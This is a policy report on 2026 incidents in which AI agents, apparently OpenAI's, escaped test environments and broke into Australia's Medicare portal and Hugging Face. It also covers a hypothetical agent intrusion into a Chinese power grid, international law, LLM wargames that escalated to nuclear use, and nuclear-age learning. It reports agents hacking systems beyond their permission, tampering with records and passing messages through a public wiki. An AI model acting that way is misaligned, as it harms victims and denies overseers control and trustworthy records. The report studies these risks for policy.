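Nobody knew for the first 54 days, so nobody could have warned Australia, even with a hotline. OpenAI then knew for 30 days before Australia did. A legal duty to report within three days, for example, would have shortened that delay by 27 days. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. He now thinks it is better to report with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

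The Australian government caused the last delay. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox for security tips, and staff found the message almost 36 hours later. They rated the incident's impact "low", and a minister's office told the prime minister's office four days after staff confirmed the flaw. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles also called the impact "relatively minor". That was reasonable because the portal held aggregate statistics, not patients' records. Officials would presumably have moved faster if hospitals had lost power.

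The victim would notice a destructive break-in sooner than a quiet one, which leaves a government unaware for months. But the victim would then know about the attack before the company did, as Hugging Face did for several days in July. The victim's government would be certain that someone had attacked but unsure who.

OpenAI also controlled when the incident would become public. On 18 September, an Australian ministerial adviser read that the company was about to disclose other incidents and asked whether it would announce this one too. When the security chief at Services Australia said he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement, the prime minister's office still did not know about the incident.

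### An agent in a Chinese power grid

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased model and asks it how much electricity a Chinese province uses at night. The figure is not public. An agent gets out of its test environment, gets into the provincial grid company's network, and looks for the answer on machines close to those that control the power supply. The table shows what happens next.

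| What happens | Who knows what | Where it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets onto the internet | A few of the firm's engineers may have seen a warning | The firm could halt the test |
| It enters the grid company's network | Nobody knows | Better defences could keep it out |
| The grid company finds an intruder and tells Beijing | Beijing knows that someone used American servers; Washington and the firm know nothing | The owner of the servers could identify its customer, if someone asked |
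| Beijing asks Washington to explain | Washington believes that none of its agencies did it | Washington could ask its AI companies before it answers |
| Washington denies any American involvement | Only the firm's unread logs show that this is false | The firm could search its logs and report at once |
| China breaks into an American grid company in reply | Washington sees an attack that looks unprovoked | Either leader could pause and compare evidence |
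| The firm finds its agent's records | Washington learns the truth; Beijing hears a new story | Chinese experts could check the records, if Washington let them |

Washington's denial may do the most damage. In May 1960, after Soviet forces shot down a U-2, the American government said it had been a weather plane. Khrushchev then revealed that he had the pilot, and a summit in Paris collapsed within days. The American government knew that story was false, whereas in the grid case it would believe its own denial. But when it changed its account, Beijing would still see a government that had denied the operation until it no longer could.

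Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Zilan Qian and Tsinghua University's Xiao Qian raise the same worry in Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*. Xiao thinks distrust increases the danger, because people would not know whether a model had gone wrong or someone had acted on purpose.

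The company's records might not convince Beijing, which would have to believe that neither the agent nor the US government had altered them. The Hugging Face agents' attempts at tampering would give skeptics a reason to doubt that. The explanation would also sound unlikely, because a Chinese official would have to tell Xi Jinping that American software had entered the grid's control rooms while looking up a number for a test.

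Washington could most easily avoid a false denial by answering that it doesn't yet know and is asking its companies. Officials would need to know whom to call at each company, and the companies would need people on duty who could search the logs quickly. There are only a handful of leading American developers, so this would take few calls. If the agent were Chinese, Beijing would have dozens of developers to ask. An open-weight model would make the search harder still, since anyone could be running it.

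All of this could happen even if the agent had done no damage. Officials in Beijing might not wait for an answer if it had shut off the power. But if it had only read some files, they might treat the intrusion as ordinary spying, which both countries do all the time and neither regards as a reason for war. Such an intrusion would probably become a crisis only if something else, such as a standoff over Taiwan, made it look like preparation for an attack.

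### Accusations, releases and thefts

Companies can also start disputes by publicly accusing a state. On 13 November 2025, Anthropic said that China had sponsored GTG-1002, its name for the hackers who had misused Claude. When a government makes such an accusation, its diplomats can choose the timing and prepare for the reply. Anthropic published two weeks after Trump and Xi had met in South Korea and agreed on a trade truce. The company had already been in touch with the authorities, so the US government had some warning, and the truce survived. But the accusation could have put the truce at risk, and no elected official had to approve it.

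Beijing may also doubt a company's motives more than a government's. Channel 4 News reports that many in China regard American AI executives' warnings as self-serving and as an attempt to hold China back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has combined his warnings with calls to restrict chip sales to China. Chinese officials could see even an accurate accusation from his company as part of that attempt.

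The release of a product can alarm a rival state even when nobody has misused it. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which can find flaws in software, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. He listed them among the threats to China's critical infrastructure. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not claim anyone had used either model against China.

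Private AI development can create a security dilemma in which the state whose rival feels threatened may not have decided to build the threatening technology. During the Cold War, a president who thought a new missile would frighten Moscow too much could cancel it, though he might have angered Congress. A president worried about a new AI model would have to persuade or compel a company to cancel it, even though the company expects to make money from it.

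The theft of a model would leave officials less time. If an American company discovered that someone had copied the parameters of its best hacking model, officials would suspect China almost automatically and would want to act before the thief could use the model. They might hack into Chinese data centres to look for it. If a criminal group had actually stolen the model, China would see the intrusion as an unprovoked American cyberattack.

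Disputes over distillation, or copying a model through its outputs, develop more slowly. The FBI and two other agencies made their accusation of distillation on 8 September, and Washington and Beijing still held a summit later that month. Governments usually respond to alleged copying with trade rules, which take months to write and give both sides time to bargain. Distillation adds to the distrust that would make a sudden incident harder to explain, but it is unlikely to start a military crisis by itself.

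### How much each government controls its firms

Homeland Security Newswire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* points out that American law imposes no general duty to disclose every incident of this kind. California has required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026, usually within 15 days. But a developer's loss of control over a model generally has to be reported only if it causes death or injury, so the Medicare break-in would probably not have qualified. The reports go to an emergency office in Sacramento rather than to the White House.

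Paul Triolo told VOA that the US and Chinese governments would each need to make their AI companies report serious incidents domestically before the two governments could warn each other. The rules would also have to require companies to search for incidents, because a company that never looked would have nothing to report. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing enormous numbers of old test runs, and it says the review now costs more than $500,000 a day and uses about 7,000 specialised chips. Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not told Services Australia.

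On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Auditors might well notice if a company's agents were getting onto the internet without permission. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Companies that sign such promises are also likely to be those with reputations to protect, and an agent from a smaller firm could cause the same crisis.

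The suspension of foreign access to Anthropic models in June 2026 was a blunter form of control. A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls, so the developer can shut out users abroad, by choice or on a government's orders. No government can shut out users who have already downloaded an open-weight model. But cutting off customers would not have stopped the agents that entered Medicare or Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running them itself.

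China's government has more ways to pressure its companies. Developers must pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. Many large firms have Communist Party committees, and the state has bought small stakes with special rights in some of them. A 2017 law requires companies to support intelligence work, and rules from 2025 require them to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, though not necessarily to the public.

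Beijing would therefore probably hear of a serious incident sooner than Washington, but foreigners might never hear of it. Homeland Security Newswire gives the example of Z.ai, which published a list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had identified. The company said the flaws were already public, but it later took the list down and announced that future findings would appear through state databases. Homeland Security Newswire infers that officials may stop Chinese laboratories from disclosing findings the laboratories want to publish. This is plausible, although Z.ai might have had its own reasons.

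Even so, party influence does not mean that officials supervise every experiment. China's licences apply to public services, not to agents that companies are testing internally. If Chinese developers were behind the attempts on Amap, agents on one Chinese company's servers spent ten days trying to get into another's systems. Outside researchers reported the attempts, and neither company commented.

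Beijing's power over its companies would also make an accident harder to explain. Americans who believe that the party controls every large Chinese firm will not readily accept that one of them lost control of its software. According to Nonzero, Stella Biderman, who heads the AI research group EleutherAI, said the Hugging Face attack would count as "an act of cyberwarfare" if the model had been Chinese. Washington's claim that a private company had acted without orders would be easier to believe, but confirming it might take weeks.

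### When a state is responsible for a company

International law does not hold a state responsible for everything its companies do. Most governments follow rules that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out in 2001. Under these rules, a company's act counts as the state's in roughly four situations:

- The law gives the company government powers, and it is using them. A private firm that runs a prison is the standard example.
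- The state instructed the company to carry out the act.
- The state directed or controlled the particular operation.
- The state adopted the act as its own afterwards.

Control is the hardest of these to establish. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States was not responsible for abuses by the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, even though it had financed, trained and equipped them. The evidence did not show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the contras committed the abuses. By that standard, a government contract with OpenAI would not make Washington responsible for an agent that escaped from one of OpenAI's own tests, and a Communist Party committee inside Tencent would not be enough to make Beijing responsible for an agent in Tencent's cloud.

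If the US military had instead hired the company to probe Chinese networks and the agent had gone further than planned, Washington would have trouble denying responsibility. China would have good reason to ask whether the company had been working for the military.

A state can also become responsible for a private act by how it responds. When students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice did not treat the initial seizure as Iran's act. The occupation became Iran's act once the government approved it and kept the hostages. Washington might be in a similar position if it refused to stop a private firm's AI agent inside the Chinese grid and used the data the agent had collected.

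A state may have failed in its own duty even when the act does not legally count as its own. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that damaged British warships, because Albania must have known the mines were there and gave no warning. The court did not need to find that Albania had laid them. States must not knowingly let others use their territory to violate another state's rights. Governments disagree about how far this duty applies to computer networks, but on a broad reading Washington would have to act once it learned of the agent.

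If the duty begins with knowledge, a government that never asks its companies about incidents may owe its neighbours less than one that does. Some lawyers would close this gap by extending the duty to what states should have known. A clear domestic duty for companies to report incidents would be more useful in a crisis, because the government would learn about them in time to act, rather than having to argue years later about what it should have known.

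Leaders could cite the law as a respectable reason for restraint. Beijing could demand that Washington stop the agent and investigate, without treating the intrusion as an American attack. But whether Washington is legally excused depends on who gave the orders, and nobody outside the company would know that in the first days.

### The case that firms have prevented crises

Companies publicly disclosed most of the known incidents, and none led to a crisis between states. Australia's prime minister complained to OpenAI's chief executive and ordered an investigation, but he did not accuse the United States of an attack. OpenAI says it has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. ChinaTalk notes that OpenAI and the outside investigators both published Chinese translations of their Hugging Face reports. Publishing these translations is close to a confidence-building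 measure, and no government had to negotiate it.

Chinese officials also mostly passed up the chance to turn the incidents into a dispute. In May and June, OpenAI agents had used a German programmers' wiki as a message board. China's Ministry of State Security presented the case as a warning about AI safety in general, according to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website*. The ministry's main complaint about OpenAI was that late disclosure made the risk worse.

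The incidents produced some accidental cooperation. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, to defend itself. A US ban on Chinese models would have denied it that help (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). American and Chinese officers held their regular maritime safety talks in November (Global Times, *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*), and the two presidents met in Shenzhen.

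This is a good record, but the companies have not been consistently open. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said nothing about the wiki for weeks. Outsiders have also found activity that companies had not announced. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*, the AI research laboratory Transluce discovered that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. Transluce also found activity aimed at other agencies, including the Justice and Commerce departments, some of which it could not clearly trace to OpenAI.

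The number of incidents is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose that there were exactly 100 independent incidents, each with the same chance *p* of causing an interstate crisis. Using the same 5 per cent test as for the 42 years without nuclear war, the highest risk compatible with no crises is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3 per cent.

At that rate, another 100 incidents would very likely cause at least one crisis. The true risk from such incidents may be far lower, since most did little harm and involved companies or friendly governments. For the same reason, they are a poor guide to the dangerous case, in which one power's agent enters the other's government systems or power grid. None of the well-documented incidents involved such a breach.

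Companies would also have less reason to be open in that case. OpenAI could apologise to Australia and risk only some embarrassment and a parliamentary hearing. An American company that found its agent had been inside a Chinese grid operator's network would have to consider whether admitting it might get its staff in China arrested, or reveal to Beijing a weakness that American spies were using. It would probably call the US government before contacting anyone in China, and officials might tell it to keep quiet.

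## Whether leaders would have time to manage a crisis

Even if an AI company reported a dangerous incident at once, leaders would need time to doubt the report, ask questions and wait for the other side's answer. Kennedy had almost a week in the Cuban missile crisis. On 16 October 1962, the day he learned about the missiles, he told his advisers that the United States was certainly going to take them out, but six days later he announced a blockade instead. The recordings of his advisers' meetings run to 43 hours, according to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Petrov had at most 25 minutes in 1983, which was enough time to ask why anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

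In the AI incidents of 2026, the software acted much faster than the people investigating it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in a matter of days, while OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare breach. Neither break-in endangered lives, so leaders had time to wait. They might not have that time if an agent were about to cut off a city's electricity.

The time leaders have to think is the time until the harm would occur, minus the time their staff need to investigate and to carry out an order. Suppose an intruder could cut the power six hours after someone first notices the intrusion. If investigators need four hours to work out what the intruder is doing, and engineers need one hour to disconnect the network, leaders have one hour to decide. The table uses invented numbers to show how AI could change this.

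| What AI speeds up | Time until the power fails | Time to investigate | Time to disconnect | Time left for leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| The attack | 3 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour | None |
| The attack and the investigation | 3 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| The investigation | 6 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour | 4 hours |

### Faster events and delegated decisions

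AI could speed up a crisis even if people still made every decision, so a promise to keep humans in control would not slow the crisis down. Handing decisions to AI is a separate danger that could arise even in a slow crisis, and it needs a different remedy.

Horowitz describes how speed alone could make nuclear forces more dangerous. A government that fears losing a conventional war within hours might plan to launch its missiles as soon as it detects an attack, or authorise field commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Humans would still give the order, but national leaders would have less time to think about it, or no say at all. People in a hurry also rely more on intuition and less on careful reasoning.

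Officers can delegate decisions to a warning system without choosing to. If they trust it too much, they may approve whatever it reports, a tendency called automation bias. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train an AI warning system on simulated attacks because there are so few real ones. The Soviet Perimeter system is a precedent for deliberate automation. By most accounts, it would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, although experts disagree about whether it was ever fully in service.

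AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a launch, but that arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines make humans more likely to start a nuclear war. Leaders generally want to control escalation themselves, and as Horowitz argues, those who trust their second-strike forces have less reason to take risks with AI. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. If they are right, it could be dangerous for an American lead in AI to make Beijing doubt that its missiles would survive.

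Militaries are much closer to delegating decisions to AI in cyber defence. Breaking Defense describes a US Army exercise in which Cyber Command and executives from 14 technology companies faced attacks on American military networks during an imagined Indo-Pacific crisis in 2027. The army's plans include a "risk continuum" policy for when to give defensive AI agents more freedom. Brandon Pugh, the army secretary's principal cyber adviser, suggested that the army might accept more risk in a conflict than in peacetime. That is sensible if the agents only disconnect the army's own computers, which staff can reconnect later. If the agents could also attack foreign networks, they would have the most freedom when a mistake was most likely to start a war.

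### The Cold War crises with an AI in charge

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* asks what might have happened if the superpowers had trusted AI with decisions about nuclear attack during the Cold War. It assumes that they would have trained the AI on the doctrine and procedures of the day. For each of three crises, it compares what that doctrine recommended with what a person actually did:

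- In 1962, Washington regarded the Western Hemisphere as closed to hostile powers, and most of Kennedy's advisers favoured air strikes. No sensor could prove that the warheads were absent, so a "cautious" AI would have destroyed the missiles before they were ready. Kennedy had seen combat and had watched his government bungle the Bay of Pigs invasion, and he held back.
- In September 1983, Soviet doctrine probably called for immediate retaliation against any incoming attack. An AI might have concluded that five missiles were an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership.
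- During Able Archer, an AI following standard procedures would probably have answered the Soviet alert with an American one, which Perroots advised against.

Brookings admits that very good AI might have chosen restraint, perhaps more reliably than some people. Its argument is a useful warning about doctrine, because rules written before a crisis can leave out the fact that matters most. But the argument depends heavily on the assumption that the AI would be trained only on launch procedures. Petrov's reasoning was ordinary deterrence theory, and an AI trained more broadly might have followed it too. In 1962, the imagined AI would have given the same advice as most of the president's advisers, so that example shows the value of one unusual president rather than of human judgement in general.

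The choice of cases also favours people, because in all three crises a human showed restraint. Miles disputes that Able Archer was even a near miss. A fair test would include human blunders that a machine might have prevented. For example, on 27 October 1962 Soviet officers shot down a U-2 without Moscow's permission, and an automatic lock on the missiles could have stopped them. Nobody can rerun these events with AI in place of people, so the counterfactual cannot show how often AI would have done worse.

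Drawing on the Cuban missile crisis, Brookings thinks the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi on human control over the use of nuclear weapons should also cover conventional strikes on nuclear forces. Such a strike could start a nuclear war even if nobody had asked an AI to launch a nuclear weapon. This recommendation does not depend on guessing what an AI would have done in the crisis.

### Experiments with simulated leaders

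Researchers can at least run experiments with present-day AI. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts, who worked in 48 teams. Each team advised an American president during a fictional crisis between a US aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. In the first round, the teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned what to do after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

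The researchers then had three OpenAI models simulate teams playing the same game, with 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. Human teams that began with a de-escalatory move went on to act aggressively 65 per cent of the time. The models did so 73 to 86 per cent of the time, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The simulated teammates hardly ever disagreed, and describing them all as pacifists or all as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

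Those models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Even at the time, the results were mixed. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes another Taiwan Strait game in which the humans escalated while the AI played defensively.

Payne, a researcher at King's College London, had three newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. In each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

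At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 far more aggressive. Its median peak on Payne's scale rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline. On that scale, 125 is nuclear signalling, 450 is tactical nuclear use and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 lost all four open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight that had a deadline.

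Payne's experiment is better evidence about leaders who think waiting means defeat than about leaders who have only ten minutes to think. The deadline meant that a player who was behind would soon lose for good. The models went through the same steps of reflection every turn, with or without a deadline, so the experiment doesn't test whether leaders with less time to think will escalate more. The deadlines also came with particular stories, such as fear of a first strike or the collapse of a regime, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories.

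Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues found much less nuclear use in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). They asked eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

Part of the gap between these results could come from repetition. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 choices in total. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, the chance of nuclear use at least once in a game would be 1 − 0.98^31, or about 47 per cent. That is about half of what Payne observed, so the rest must have come from something else, such as the models, the scenarios or how the players reacted to each other.

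The benchmark also found that models often gave different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent of these prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser with only ten minutes would probably ask once and miss the disagreement that asking repeatedly could reveal.

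None of this shows how a real president would behave. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models produce data about the models, whereas wargames are meant to study human judgement. They suspect that models escalate partly because the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and because governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Models do not fear for their families or get tired. Human players know that nobody will really die, but organisers can ask them afterwards what they were thinking and compare their answers with what they did.

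### Exercises with people

Recent exercises with human players suggest that officials could lose much of their time working out what is happening. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, participants had no agreed triggers for treating an AI incident as a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise likely to cause similar confusion, in which players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference. Governments could save time by agreeing on triggers beforehand, which would not require AI.

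Exercises like these are less informative about very short deadlines. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), NATO defence attachés faced an AI-played opponent modelled on Russia. The game divided about 24 hours of crisis into five turns of nearly five hours each. That pace is reasonable for diplomacy, but an automated cyberattack could finish within a single turn.

### The case that AI gives leaders more time

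The false alarm of 1983 also supports the case for better machines. A warning system that could recognise sunlight on clouds would not have raised the alarm, so Petrov would not have had to judge whether it was real. AI could also translate an opponent's messages, search a company's logs and compare satellite images within minutes. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* adds that analysts could use AI before a crisis to study where escalation tends to get out of control and where leaders can contain it.

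Better warning helps only if people remain sceptical of it. In the earlier example, officers who caught 95 per cent of false alarms had a 60 per cent chance of catching all ten. Suppose a new AI system eliminated eight of the ten, but officers trusted it so much that they caught only 70 per cent of the remaining two. Their chance of catching both would be 49 per cent, so the new system would have increased the danger. If they caught 80 per cent, their chance would be 64 per cent, slightly better than before. Horowitz expects people to overrate a new technology at first and sometimes to underrate it later, which would make the first years the most dangerous.

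Most AI disputes also leave leaders plenty of time. China's government took eight days to decide against using its minerals ban after the chip rule of November 2026, and arguments about copied models have lasted for months. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps worries about a long period of ambiguity. Such a period would give governments time to talk, but also time to become more suspicious.

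Even a sudden cyberattack usually doesn't force leaders to retaliate quickly. If someone shut down an American water company, engineers would have to act within hours, but the president could wait weeks before accusing anyone, because the country's missiles would still be intact. The exception is an attack that seems to threaten the missiles, or the systems that detect an attack and carry the president's orders, because a leader might then fear losing the ability to retaliate. It would therefore be worth keeping AI agents away from those systems even if every other kind of AI incident proved manageable.

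### Measuring the time gained or lost

Governments could start by recording when each serious AI incident began, when someone noticed it, when investigators identified the cause, and when it could no longer be stopped. If investigations sped up more than attacks did, leaders would be gaining time. The incidents of 2026 suggest that leaders are losing time, but most were quiet intrusions that nobody was looking for.

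A larger version of the Lamparth experiment could test how leaders use the time they have. Teams of officials would face the same ambiguous incident, half with an AI assistant and half without. Some would have 20 minutes to decide and others a day. The assistant should sometimes be confidently wrong, because researchers could not detect automation bias with a tool that was always right. If 30 per cent of unassisted teams retaliated against the wrong country and AI cut that to 15 per cent, researchers would need about 120 teams in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That makes 240 teams for each deadline, five times the 48 that Lamparth and colleagues recruited.

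## Whether rivals learn restraint without a near disaster

Within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. No exercise can reproduce the fear that Kennedy and Khrushchev felt during the crisis. If governments learn restraint only from such fear, the United States and China may have to live through an AI crisis before they become careful.

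### Five lessons of the nuclear age

The best-known account of how the superpowers learned is *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987), by Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who worked on nuclear policy in the Carter administration. Nye distinguished simple learning from complex learning. In simple learning, a government finds better means to its existing ends, such as adding a lock to a bomb. In complex learning, it changes its ends because it has found that they conflict with each other or can't be achieved, as when it gives up the hope of winning a nuclear war.

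Nye looked for learning in five areas and found different amounts in each. His later essay, *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (2011), describes more fully what the two governments came to believe.

| Area | What Washington learned | What Moscow learned | What they did together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive power | Hydrogen bombs would destroy whatever a war was meant to win | The same, separately | Declared in 1985 that nobody can win a nuclear war |
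| Control problems | False alarms and accidents could start a war | The same | Hotline, 1963; agreements on nuclear accidents and naval incidents, 1971–72 |
| Proliferation | Civil nuclear exports can help a buyer build a bomb | The same, after helping China | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 |
| Arms-race stability | Racing is expensive and risky | The same | Limits on missiles and missile defences, 1972 |
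| Force structure | Little that made its forces less threatening | Little that made its forces less threatening | Not much until the late 1980s |

The two sides usually reached the same belief separately, long before they acted on it together. Khrushchev recalled that when he became party leader in 1953 and learned the facts about nuclear weapons, he couldn't sleep for several days, until he convinced himself that neither side could ever use them. It took another 32 years for an American president and a Soviet leader to say jointly that nobody should fight a nuclear war.

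Khrushchev learned this without a crisis. Nye attributes the lesson to weapons tests and modelling, especially after the invention of the hydrogen bomb. The superpowers also began to cooperate against the spread of nuclear weapons in the mid-1960s without having nearly fought a war over it. Close calls mattered most in the second area, control problems, because a government can't easily calculate that its own pilots will get lost or that its satellites will register sunlight as missiles.

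Officials within the same government can also learn different lessons. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who commanded America's nuclear bombers, told a civilian adviser that he would attack first if he saw Soviet planes massing. When the adviser objected that this was not national policy, LeMay replied that it was his policy. Nye gives a Soviet example from 1965. General Talenskii called the belief that nuclear war could still serve political ends a dangerous illusion, while Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin warned that ruling out victory would lead to "moral disarmament".

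The two sides learned least about force structure. In 1960 the US Strategic Air Command planned a single huge strike on both the Soviet Union and China because it treated them as one bloc. Later plans were more selective, but both superpowers kept forces that could strike first. They did sometimes copy each other. In one case of simple learning that took no crisis, the US Air Force watched the Soviets keep their rail-mobile SS-24 missiles in garrisons and decided that it might be safe enough to do the same.

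### Experience and fear

If experience teaches restraint, states that have just acquired nuclear weapons should behave differently from those that have had them for decades. Michael Horowitz, who later proposed the autonomous incidents agreement, tested this with statistical models and case studies in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict* (2009). He examined militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, to see whether the target responded in kind. He found that acquiring nuclear weapons makes a state significantly more likely to respond to military challenges, and makes other states more likely to respond to the challenges it issues, but that both effects reverse over time.

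This pattern is consistent with learning but doesn't prove it. Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, and for the oldest of them, the inexperienced years were also the early years of the Cold War. The share of disputes that draw a response could also fall because opponents have learned to give way. Suppose a new nuclear state starts ten disputes and its opponents respond to six. Thirty years later, it starts twenty and they respond to four. The share has dropped from 60 to 20 per cent, even though the state has become more aggressive.

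Michael Cohen, a political scientist, argues in *Fear and Learning in Tehran* (2015) that leaders learn restraint through fear. He draws on psychological experiments in which people who have seen frightening images, such as pictures of snakes, take fewer risks in their next choices. Leaders who believe a nuclear war is hours or days away come to associate their own risky policy with that fear, and afterwards they avoid similar policies. The effect depends on their believing that they have some control over whether war breaks out. Those who think they have no control become hardly more cautious, because they don't expect caution to help.

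| Leader | When his country could use nuclear weapons | When he feared nuclear war | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev | 1959, when missiles could reach the enemy | October 1962 | No new ultimatum over Berlin and no missiles sent back to Cuba |
| Mao | 1964 | 1969 | No further use of force against Soviet positions |
| Musharraf | About 1990 | May 2002 | Secret talks with India and fewer deaths in Kashmir |

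Khrushchev said that it "would have been insane not to have been scared". The Chinese case is less familiar but matters more here. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed river island. By the autumn Mao thought the Soviet Union might respond with a nuclear attack. Workers dug tunnels under Chinese cities, the country's leaders left Beijing, and in October China's missile forces went on their highest alert.

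China had a nuclear fright of its own, which partly answers the worry that it took no part in the superpowers' learning. But its leaders learned from Soviet threats, not from dealing with Washington, and those leaders are now dead. Xi Jinping was 16 at the time. Cohen expects a leader's successors to be cautious because they will probably have felt the same fear, but that reasoning can hold for a generation or so at best.

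Cohen's theory is difficult to test because nobody can measure a leader's fear directly. Part of his evidence for Musharraf's fear is newspaper coverage. Pakistan's English-language papers published about eight times as much on the crisis in the last week of May 2002 as they had when militants attacked India's parliament the previous December. The coverage shows that the country was alarmed, but Musharraf was also under heavy American pressure after the attacks of September 2001. Cohen replies that Pakistan made no meaningful concessions to that pressure.

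### Lessons that faded or went the wrong way

Relations between the superpowers became dangerous again in the early 1980s, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that they learned lasting restraint from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Brezhnev was part of the Soviet leadership during that crisis, yet he sent troops into Afghanistan in 1979. American leaders also continued to use nuclear threats. In October 1969 Nixon secretly raised the alert level of American nuclear forces to pressure Moscow, and he approved another alert during the Middle East war of 1973.

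A defender of nuclear learning could answer that the most important lessons survived. The superpowers did not fight each other directly in the 1980s, and neither issued an ultimatum like those over Berlin. Perroots chose not to respond to the Soviet alert in November 1983. This is a fair reply, but it is a much more modest claim than the original. The rivals may have learned where they could safely fight, which would fit Atwell and Logan's finding that nuclear states fight each other through proxies.

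The calm after 1962 has other possible causes. The Berlin Wall had already stopped East Germans from leaving through West Berlin, so Khrushchev had less to gain from another crisis there. The Soviet leadership also concluded from Cuba that it must never again face the Americans with so few missiles. Moscow added well over a thousand long-range launchers in the next ten years, though it had probably planned some of them before the crisis. Even so, the scare seems to have made Moscow both more cautious about confrontation and in more of a hurry to arm.

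Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, whose statistics on pairs of nuclear states appear earlier in this report, argue that neither theory nor history supports the hope that nuclear states naturally become more moderate. This account of their argument comes from NDU Press (2024), the US National Defense University's publisher.

South Asia is the hardest case for the hope that rivals can learn restraint without a near disaster. India at first kept its small nuclear arsenal disassembled and under civilian control, and planned to use it only in retaliation. In February 1999 it signed a declaration with Pakistan on avoiding accidents and conflict, but the Kargil war began within months. Indian officials concluded that Pakistan was using its nuclear weapons to shield attacks by conventional forces and militants, so they prepared for limited wars and kept some of India's nuclear weapons ready for faster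 use. India's arsenal grew from at most 40 warheads in 2000 to about 150 in 2020.

Cohen's evidence of moderation is weaker now than when he published it. Indian aircraft bombed a target inside Pakistan in 2019, and in May 2025 the two countries attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days. If fear did restrain Musharraf, who left office in 2008, that restraint doesn't seem to have passed to the governments that followed.

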